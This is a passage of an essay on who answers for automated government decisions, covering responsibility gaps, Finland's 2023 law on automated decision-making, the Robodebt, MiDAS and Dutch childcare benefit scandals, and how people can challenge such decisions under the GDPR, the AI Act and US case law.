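Even then, someone decided to use the system. Johannes Himmelreich makes a version of this reply in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that commanders can be responsible for the harm autonomous weapons do because command gives them a form of control even if they don't direct each action. The same reasoning applies to an agency head, who may be unable to predict that a model will refuse Pike but can find out that it gets about 2% of claims wrong, and can choose whether to launch it, test it further or send every refusal to a caseworker.

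This convincingly answers the broad claim that nobody is responsible for what a learning system does, but it is less convincing as a way to assign blame for every error. Suppose the head tested the model properly, published its error rate, provided quick appeals and still got Pike's claim wrong. The head is responsible for taking the risk, but it may have been a reasonable one, in which case nobody deserves blame. The agency should still explain the mistake and pay Pike.

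In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate problems that the single word "gap" tends to combine:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm, as when a carefully tested model makes a rare mistake.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot make sense of their own part in what happened. The officer in the approval queue may honestly not know why the refusal seemed right.
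- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who use public power. Pike's agency might have bought a score whose factors are a trade secret.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, people who could prevent harm do not realise that doing so is their job. The analyst may assume that the tester will check for late wages, while the tester assumes that the analyst did.

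A remedy for one gap may do little about another. Publishing the income rule would help Pike get an explanation, but the tester could still think that late wages were someone else's concern. For public bodies, the culpability gap may be the least urgent of the four, because an agency can explain and repair an error even when nobody is at fault. It can't do either if nobody understands the system or feels obliged to check it.

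Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would close the gaps by designing for *meaningful human control*. This idea comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), in which Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

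Pike's refusal fails the tracking condition under every arrangement, because her real earnings did not affect the result. Some arrangements could have met the condition more easily than others. A caseworker who reads payslips can respond to the two blank months, and so can software with a rule for late wages, but a supervisor who sees only totals cannot.

An approval queue's log names an officer for every claim, but an officer who does not understand the draft does not satisfy the tracing condition. A binding system could satisfy it if an official had studied the income rule, knew whom it would hurt and accepted responsibility for using it. So a binding decision can be easier to trace to a responsible person than one an officer approved, even though no person handled the individual case.

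### Finland's search for a responsible official

Finland has had to write something like the tracing condition into law. Section 118 of its constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone whose rights are violated or who suffers a loss through an unlawful act can seek the official's punishment and claim damages from the official or the public body. The Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande*, the bill behind the 2023 reform, explains that this criminal liability applies only to human beings, so an agency cannot take an official's place. But the tax administration alone was making at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, and it was unclear whose official acts they were.

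An earlier bill would have made the director general of the migration service answerable for its automated decisions. Parliament's constitutional law committee called this arrangement imaginary and artificial, because it was unclear which acts the director general would answer for. The experts who set the rules worked under general official accountability, but the committee considered this too indirect.

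The social insurance institution, Kela, said it could always identify the responsible unit and official from its documents. The Chancellor of Justice, who oversees the legality of official conduct, doubted that this was enough. The Chancellor warned that the chain from an act to its consequence could become so complicated that holding anyone criminally liable would be almost impossible, which is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

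*Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd* (2022), an opinion by the constitutional committee (Grundlagsutskottet), repeated that automation must not make the rules on official accountability meaningless. The committee found that even the new bill, as drafted, was unclear about who would answer for what, and it required changes.

The final act, *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023) in Finlands författningssamling, Finland's statute book, took effect on 1 May 2023. It gave agencies 18 months to bring older systems into line. It does not make anyone answer for each automated decision. Instead, it attaches duties to people at several points in a system's life:

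| Person | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| The official who approves the documented rules | Checking that the rules are lawful |
| The person in charge of quality assurance | Ensuring that the system matches those rules before launch and after changes |
| The person in charge of quality control and errors | Monitoring the decisions and dealing with mistakes |
| Whoever takes the "introduction decision" | Deciding to put the system into use, with reasons |

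The documented rules must show how the agency investigates each case, hears the person concerned and gives reasons. For at least five years after deciding a case, the agency must be able to show which rules it applied and at which stages a human took part. In *Betänkande FvUB 39/2022 rd* (2022), the Finnish Parliament's administration committee gave the official who approves the rules a central role in keeping the system lawful.

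Suppose Pike's benefit office were in Finland and the law based her award on her normal monthly income. If the approved rules used her latest month's income instead, the official who approved them would have to answer for that. If the approved rules used a three-month average but the software did not, the person in charge of quality assurance would have to answer. If dozens of late-paid workers complained and nothing changed, the person in charge of errors would have to answer. If the statute itself required the latest month, none of them would have broken the law, and Pike's complaint would be with parliament.

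An official commits an offence by intentionally or negligently breaching an official duty, unless the breach is minor as a whole. Under the criminal code, the penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison for an intentional breach, and a warning or a fine for a negligent one. The 2023 act applies the same criminal liability to public employees who are not formally civil servants, except that a court cannot remove them from office.

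The public body pays compensation first, and it remains liable for faulty decision-making even if nobody can trace the fault to a particular employee. An official who was only slightly negligent pays nothing, and courts usually reduce what a more careless official has to repay.

Pike would not receive all these names. Under the text in the Finnish Parliament's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* (2022), her letter would have to disclose that the decision was automated and where to find the introduction decision, but it would not have to name a contact person. The introduction decision must state who made it, and the agency must publish it on its website. She could therefore learn who launched the system even if her letter named nobody.

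Private contractors largely escape this form of accountability. The government had proposed making contractors who help with testing and technical repairs criminally liable as if they were public officials. Parliament dropped the clause, according to the administration committee's (Hallintovaliokunta) Finnish-language report, *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp* (2022). The committee compared a contractor's test report to an expert opinion, which does not bind the agency. An agency that accepts a poor report therefore keeps final responsibility for the system's quality.

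A study by Nordic and Baltic legal scholars for the Nordic Council of Ministers describes Finland as far advanced in dealing with liability for automated decisions. The act has a clear advantage over an approval queue, because an official can spend weeks examining one set of rules, while an officer with 900 drafts an hour has no time to examine any of them. But the act does not require the agency to give the named people enough time to examine the rules, or the power to stop a launch. A junior official who has to sign off on rules two days before a deadline could become a moral crumple zone too.

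The new duties do not cover approval queues. In such a queue, the officer answers for each refusal as their own official act, even if they had no real chance to check it.

### Should accountability aim to punish?

The Finnish legal scholar Hirvonen doubts that the threat of punishment makes automated decisions safer, and asks whether official accountability could do more to help agencies learn from mistakes, share what they know and compensate people for harm. The argument draws on research into accidents in aviation, medicine and railways. Trials discourage staff from reporting errors, and they tend to put the blame for an accident with many causes on one or two people.

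Suppose the official who approved the benefit office's income rule realises after the launch that it wrongly refuses seven late-paid people a day. Reporting this at once could lead to an investigation for negligence. If the official keeps quiet for 100 working days, the office will refuse another 700 people who are entitled to help with their rent. Under Finnish law, officials can be punished for negligence, which discourages reporting, but the agency must also document errors and correct them without delay.

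Hirvonen would keep personal accountability. EU aviation law protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who commit wilful misconduct, an approach safety researchers call *just culture*. Hirvonen thinks the Finnish rules can be compatible with this if only serious breaches lead to criminal liability, and suggests adjusting the threshold for punishment if necessary. Clear duties can also protect officials by limiting what each one has to answer for.

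There are good reasons not to copy aviation too closely. Airlines have detailed safety rules and long experience of reporting incidents, while the regulation of automated decisions is much newer. Officials also exercise state power, and people who cannot choose another benefit office have a strong claim to see those officials held to account. An agency might learn very slowly from its mistakes if learning from them were all it promised to do.

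Hirvonen also suspects that personal liability may remain mostly symbolic, because it is hard to prove that one official's act caused a particular harm. *Tjänsteansvar i den offentliga förvaltningen* (2022), a study for the Finnish government, recommends strengthening organisations' responsibility, for example through precise duties for managers or financial penalties for the organisation itself. Such penalties would avoid blaming a junior official, but taxpayers would ultimately pay a fine on Pike's benefit office, and she might receive none of the money.

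Compensation would help Pike more directly, and under Finnish law she would not need to identify a guilty official to get it. But someone who fails to appeal without a good reason cannot recover losses that an appeal would have prevented, so she could lose her claim if she trusted the letter and looked for a cheaper room instead of appealing.

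## Who bore the consequences in past failures?

After three of the best-documented failures of automation in government, taxpayers paid most of the compensation, while the ministers, officials and companies involved fared very differently. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system, governments used software to accuse people of owing money, often before any official had looked at their case. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials made the accusations themselves, using a risk model to choose some of the families they checked.

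Whether a system was advisory or binding does not predict well who took the blame. If it did, most of the blame in the Netherlands would have fallen on the officials who handled the files, and in Australia and Michigan it would have fallen on whoever chose the software's rules.

### Robodebt

Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits each fortnight from the earnings people report. The Department of Human Services had long compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office, and its staff investigated the differences. From 2015, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department left most of this work to recipients, sending them letters that asked them to explain the differences, sometimes for wages from several years earlier. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software divided their annual income by 26, treated the result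 as their earnings for every fortnight, and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for half the year while earning nothing, then takes a job paying $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | Earnings per fortnight while claiming | Benefit due per fortnight | Debt over 13 fortnights |
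|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| What the software assumed | 1,000 | 150 | 4,550 |

She reported everything correctly, but the software still calculates a debt of 4,550. The method could also understate a debt. If she had earned the 26,000 while claiming and hidden it, she would owe 6,500, but the software would still calculate 4,550. Joan Pike lost her rent support because the benefit office looked at too short a period, whereas Robodebt used one that was too long.

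Several people were in a position to stop the scheme. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, described the errors to the head of Human Services in 2017. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no court had to consider the question, and it went on using averages for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but a senior official misled him.

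Deanna Amato, a former student helped by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded that the debt was invalid and stopped raising debts from averages alone. Justice Bernard Murphy later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), some people went without food or took their own lives as a result of the scheme.

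A change of government led to a fuller investigation. Labor promised a royal commission during the 2022 election campaign and set one up after winning, as TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reported. The commissioner, the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel witnesses to give evidence. In her 2023 report, she called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he had not asked why his department no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation.

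### What Robodebt cost, and whom

The government agreed to refund the money it had collected. In 2021 it also settled a class action for A$112 million, which covered interest on that money and the lawyers' costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement in 2024, after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence. The government then agreed to a much larger one, which the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put at A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is compensation and the rest is costs. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for it, so they will receive A$3,800 each on average. People who missed the registration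 deadline in March get nothing. The New Daily reports that the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

The Robodebt lawsuit included a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) lists "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence" among its subjects. But because the parties settled, no trial decided whether any minister or official had committed misfeasance.

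Disciplinary proceedings went further. By June 2024 the Public Service Commissioner had found that four current and three former public servants had breached their duties, and The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* lists possible penalties ranging from a reprimand or fine to demotion. The final number found in breach was 12, including two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Anyone who had already left the public service did not face these penalties.

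Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. It argued that the royal commission had already examined their conduct and that a new investigation was unlikely to find much more. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and decided that an investigation was in the public interest. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the hearings took place in private. The result came out in March 2026, almost three years after the referrals.

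NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six people investigated engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, did not engage in corrupt conduct.

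Both findings concern the deception of other officials, not the debts. The full report, NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), accepts that Withnell may have come to believe that the scheme needed no new legislation. The commission considered him corrupt because he deliberately misled his colleagues anyway. An official who had honestly recommended the same unlawful formula would not have been corrupt, but the student would still have received a demand for 4,550.

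Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that the investigation cleared him of misleading Cabinet. He has an obvious interest in that reading, but the NACC did disagree with Holmes on important points. Its conclusion that he was not corrupt does not settle whether he was a competent minister, which is for parliament and voters to judge.

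Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The NACC decided that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because courts cannot use key admissions that witnesses made during its investigation. An inquiry can learn more if it compels people to answer, but the law then often bars prosecutors from using those answers against them in a criminal trial. One victim called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*.

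### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, and a mismatch could start a fraud case. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud without any official considering the case.

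Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two records cannot prove. Even so, the agency could demand the benefit back with a penalty of four times the amount, so a person who had received US$1,000 could owe US$5,000 plus interest. It could collect the money from their wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers who represented claimants noticed the pattern. A trade union and several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone. It then reviewed its earlier findings. In the first 22,427 automatic cases, it found no fraud in 93%. The 93% figure is famous, but the completed review, published in August 2017, is more informative because it covers more cases and separates those in which staff took part:

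| | Fraud findings | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, but human review may not be the reason, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Staff may have received cases in which the claimant had replied, for example, and these could have been easier to judge. Even if human review accounts for the whole difference, staff still helped to wrongly accuse nearly 10,000 people of fraud. A reversal does not always mean that the person was entitled to the money, since someone can receive too much through an honest mistake.

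The agency returned about US$21 million, and the state moved its director to another job in January 2017. People who had lost a tax refund or part of their wages also wanted compensation. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state first argued that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit ran from the seizure of their money, not from the earlier fraud notice. This allowed some of the claims to proceed, because people often learned what had happened only when the agency took their money.

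The state then argued that people could claim damages from it for breaching the Michigan constitution only if the legislature had allowed such claims. The court rejected this argument by four votes to three in July 2022. The constitution guarantees a fair process before the state takes someone's property, and the majority held that courts could award damages for breaking that guarantee. If one more judge had sided with the state, it might have had to pay only the refunds. Three months after the ruling, the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

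In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v SAS*, claimants sued agency officials and the vendors SAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. The officials relied on *qualified immunity*, an American rule that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the main claim against them continue. The court held that the right to proper notice and a hearing before losing benefits was already clearly established, and that using software to make the decisions did not change that.

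That ruling only stopped the officials from escaping the case at an early stage. In 2023 the same court ruled against the claimants on a later appeal, and no trial ever decided whether any official or vendor was liable. The vendors' responsibility is the hardest to judge without a trial, which might have shown whether they had only built what the agency ordered or had known that the software was accusing innocent people.

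### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years it treated minor errors in their paperwork as grounds for reclaiming the entire amount. If a family received €15,000 but could prove that it had paid only €700 of the €1,000 it was supposed to contribute, the authority would demand all €15,000 back instead of a proportionate part. It often refused to let parents repay in instalments if it suspected them of serious fault.

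From 2013 the authority used a model to choose some of the applications for checking. The model was trained on past applications that officials had labelled correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The applications with the highest scores went to officials, who could ask the parents for more evidence and stop their payments.

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could check the paperwork, but could not know that nationality had contributed to the score, let alone correct for it. If they found even a trivial error, the all-or-nothing rule left the applicant with a ruinous debt.

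The model was only part of the problem. In some of the most notorious cases, a fraud team had suspected everyone who used a particular childcare agency, which required no model. The all-or-nothing rule also caused much of the harm, whether officials noticed a family through a score, a tip or a random check. Better software would have spared some families, but many others would still have lost their entire benefit over a missing receipt.

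People inside and outside the authority warned that it was treating parents unlawfully. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The highest court for benefit cases upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. Persistent work by a lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament finally exposed the scandal.

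In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), criticised ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet resigned the following month, though an election was due in March anyway. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and he stayed in office until 2024. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, had already resigned in 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

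The Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for a secret list of suspected fraudsters. Taxpayers ultimately paid both fines. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, largely because Dutch law gives the state and its officials immunity when they perform certain public tasks. Finnish officials would have had less protection from prosecution.

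The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and it has recognised more than 40,000, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion. Many parents had lost far more than €30,000, and assessing their actual losses family by family has taken years.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In a more recent failure, AI's role is still only alleged. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) counts 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, while the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) counts at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible and to consider the strike a war crime, according to The Straits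 Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US government rejects that report and has not publicly accepted responsibility. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the intelligence was years out of date and that some staff relied too much on Maven, a targeting and command system made by Palantir, expecting it to flag stale information. The officials also blamed a rushed schedule and cuts that had reduced one command's civilian protection team from ten people to one. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 27 November, although the officials had said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

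### Did the arrangement decide who answered?

The results for the three benefit systems do not follow the arrangement:

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually decided | Software, unless the person supplied evidence | Software in about two-thirds of the fraud findings | Officials |
| Politicians | Criticism from an inquiry | No major consequence | The cabinet resigned |
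| Officials | 12 people found in breach of duty, two found corrupt | Director moved | No prosecutions |
| Vendors | Not a central issue | Sued, but no finding of liability at trial | Not a central issue |
| Who paid | The public | The public | The public |

Robodebt and MiDAS worked in similar ways, but the Robodebt inquiry led to findings against named officials and the MiDAS lawsuits did not. The Dutch officials decided cases themselves, and the cabinet bore the heaviest consequence. None of the three failures fits the *moral crumple zone* well, because the best-known findings concern senior people rather than the clerks who handled the files.

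Robodebt offers better evidence that the forum matters, because the claimants settled twice over the same scheme. The first settlement gave them A$112 million and the second another A$475 million, although the software had worked in the same way all along. The main change between the settlements was that a royal commission had forced officials to produce documents and answer questions. Public anger and a new government may also have helped, but neither was a change to the arrangement itself. In Michigan, the state settled three months after the court ruled that it could be liable for damages.

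Such forums depend partly on luck. Australia might have had no royal commission if Labor had lost the 2022 election. The organisation under investigation controls the report on Minab. In October, sources said that senior Pentagon officials wanted to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release. Several people normally review a military target before a strike, so there should be people to question, but no forum has yet made them explain themselves in public.

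Whether a system is advisory or binding probably matters more for putting things right. Because Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, the concession in Amato's case undermined hundreds of thousands of other debts, and the department could find them by searching its records. The Dutch authority could not rerun a formula to find the families its officials had treated unreasonably. Victims of a binding system are therefore easier to find and can more easily sue together.

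Punishing people after a failure doesn't necessarily prevent the next one. The NACC made no new recommendations because it thought that reforms already in place would prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct. That may be right about misleading Cabinet or an ombudsman, but it hardly applies to honest officials who adopt a bad formula. The department behind Australia's aged care tool had not complied with two of the royal commission's recommendations on automation.

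A more basic reason for caution is that these cases are famous because a court, an inquiry or a journalist exposed them, so courts, inquiries and journalists were bound to look important. The list would not include an agency that wrongly refused 300 people if none of them found a lawyer, or one that noticed its mistake in the first week and quietly repaid everyone. Clerks may also take the blame quite often for small errors that never reach a newspaper, in which case the absence of crumple zones here is misleading.

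Three or four cases are also too few to separate the effect of the arrangement from the effects of other differences between them. The Netherlands has coalition governments, Michigan's courts had to decide whether the state could be liable, and Australia had a new government willing to investigate its predecessor. All three benefit scandals involved reclaiming money, so they may be a poor guide to systems that refuse visas or allocate care. Nor can we tell from them whether automation fails more often than officials working alone, because that requires counting errors in both.

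A fairer test would sample automated systems instead of starting from scandals. An audit office could pick 200 systems at random, count the wrong decisions each had made, and trace what happened to the people responsible. It would probably find some large errors that nobody had answered for, and it could then compare arrangements among failures of similar size. Until someone does this, the case that any arrangement holds people to account rests mainly on argument.

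## How can a person challenge a decision under each arrangement?

Robodebt's income averaging ended because Deanna Amato took her debt to court with the help of legal aid lawyers. Hundreds of thousands of other people had similar debts, and few of them could have done the same. To overturn a wrong decision, a person usually has to learn what produced it, get the reasons, check the facts, reach a reviewer who can change the result, and get a useful remedy. If four in five of the people who reached each step completed it, only about a third would complete all five.

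### Learning that a system was involved

Under the GDPR, the benefit office must tell Joan Pike if software alone refused her claim, even if a supervisor was watching. The office usually has no such duty if a caseworker refused the claim on the software's advice, so Pike may never learn about the advice.

People can struggle to find out whether a government agency automates its decisions, even where the law allows it to. In October 2025, staff of the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, to see what a member of the public could find with simple searches. According to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, only four agencies (17%) disclosed that they automated decisions, and those four were unclear about how they did so. Nine mentioned automation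 without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

The 17% is the share of the 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions that disclose doing so, but some of the 23 may not use that authority. Besides the four that disclose it, the OAIC found outside evidence that two more agencies probably automated decisions. The share of automating agencies that disclose it would be two-thirds if only those six automate decisions, and 17% if all 23 do. Nobody can tell from the websites which figure is closer to the truth.

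An Australian rule due to take effect on 10 December 2026 will also require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The words "substantially shapes" should cover many advisory systems. But a privacy policy describes what an agency does in general, so someone like Pike would still have to ask whether software had shaped her own refusal.

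Australian law also forbids an agency to disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it, the OAIC explains. If Pike had known that only the latest month counted, she could have waited for April's wages of 600 before claiming. An Australian office that had not published such a rule might therefore be unable to use it against her.

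### What counts as an explanation?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not adequately explained its assessment. The agency supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

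CK went back to court, and the case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

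An expert for the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year, which would have let her check whether the agency's account was true. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave priority to an explanation she could understand. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A country cannot create a blanket exemption for trade secrets.

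A fixed rule is easy to explain in this way. The office could write to Pike: "We used your March income of 1,800. You would have qualified with less than 1,100." She would see at once what had gone wrong. If a learned model had refused her, the office might similarly tell her that she would have qualified if she were ten years older. That could help her show discrimination, but not find a mistake in her file.

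### When an official gives the reasons

An official who takes advice from software writes their own reasons for the decision, and these may leave the advice out. Even if the reasons mention the software, it can be impossible to show how much it influenced the decision.

Eric Loomis had this difficulty in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. He scored as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

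Loomis could check the 21 answers about his past that the COMPAS report listed, such as how often the police had arrested him. But neither he nor the judge could see how the tool turned answers like these into scores, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. An expert for the defence testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

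In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS risk scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool overrates the risk from minority offenders.

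These limits are hard to apply. If a judge concludes from a high score that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the obvious alternative is prison, but judges are not supposed to use the score to decide whether to imprison someone.

Loomis's trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. Loomis had almost no way to contest that claim. In the bail trial in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, the tool's recommendation changed about six decisions in a hundred, and no judge's explanation could have shown which six. The duty to give independent reasons stops judges from relying on a score alone, but a judge influenced by the score can still write reasons that never mention it.

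Secrecy also hurt Loomis when he objected to the tool's use of gender. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, yet Loomis had to prove that the judge had actually relied on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if an official made the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

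The Act's definition of AI generally leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 86 would not cover the latest-month rule. The GDPR does cover such software, but gives a special right to an explanation only when it decides alone. Together, the two laws leave a gap:

| | Software follows fixed rules | High-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under the GDPR |
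| An official decides after seeing the output | Neither | Explanation under the AI Act |

If a caseworker refused Pike on the software's advice, the legal protections for automated decisions would cover her only if caseworkers followed the output so closely that the SCHUFA ruling applied. Otherwise, she would have to rely on the ordinary duty of public bodies to give reasons.

The AI Act set August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. A delay would weaken the right to an explanation in practice, because those duties include keeping records that a good explanation may depend on.

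### Checking the data and the calculation

Data protection law lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected. This would help Pike if the office had confused her with another cleaner, but it doesn't help here because she did receive 1,800 in March. She has to challenge the rule, and if the rule is binding and published, she knows what to challenge. If a caseworker instead found the payroll figure more believable than her payslips, she has to show that this judgement was unreasonable.

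Sometimes the person affected by a decision cannot check the calculation behind it. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly on scores from the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on test results. SAS kept its method secret from the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Their expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores.

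Known mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and that this might change everyone else's scores. A teacher could therefore get a lower score because of an error in a colleague's data.

In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to continue. He compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the evidence themselves, and Smith held that the teachers needed a similar opportunity to check their scores.

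The district replied that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe this, because the district had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective and had made low scores an official reason for not renewing a contract.

Smith's approach seems more realistic than the one in *Loomis*, because he looked at how the institution wanted people to use the scores, not just at an official's account of one case. But the district fell far short of its goal, removing only 20% to 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. Under the SCHUFA test, a court might well have found that the scores did not determine who lost their job. Smith's question was different, since even a teacher with a good chance of staying needs a way to expose a wrong score.

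The judge did not rule that the scores were inaccurate. He also dismissed the teachers' other claims, including their argument that the system was irrational, because the US Constitution lets governments use blunt tools.

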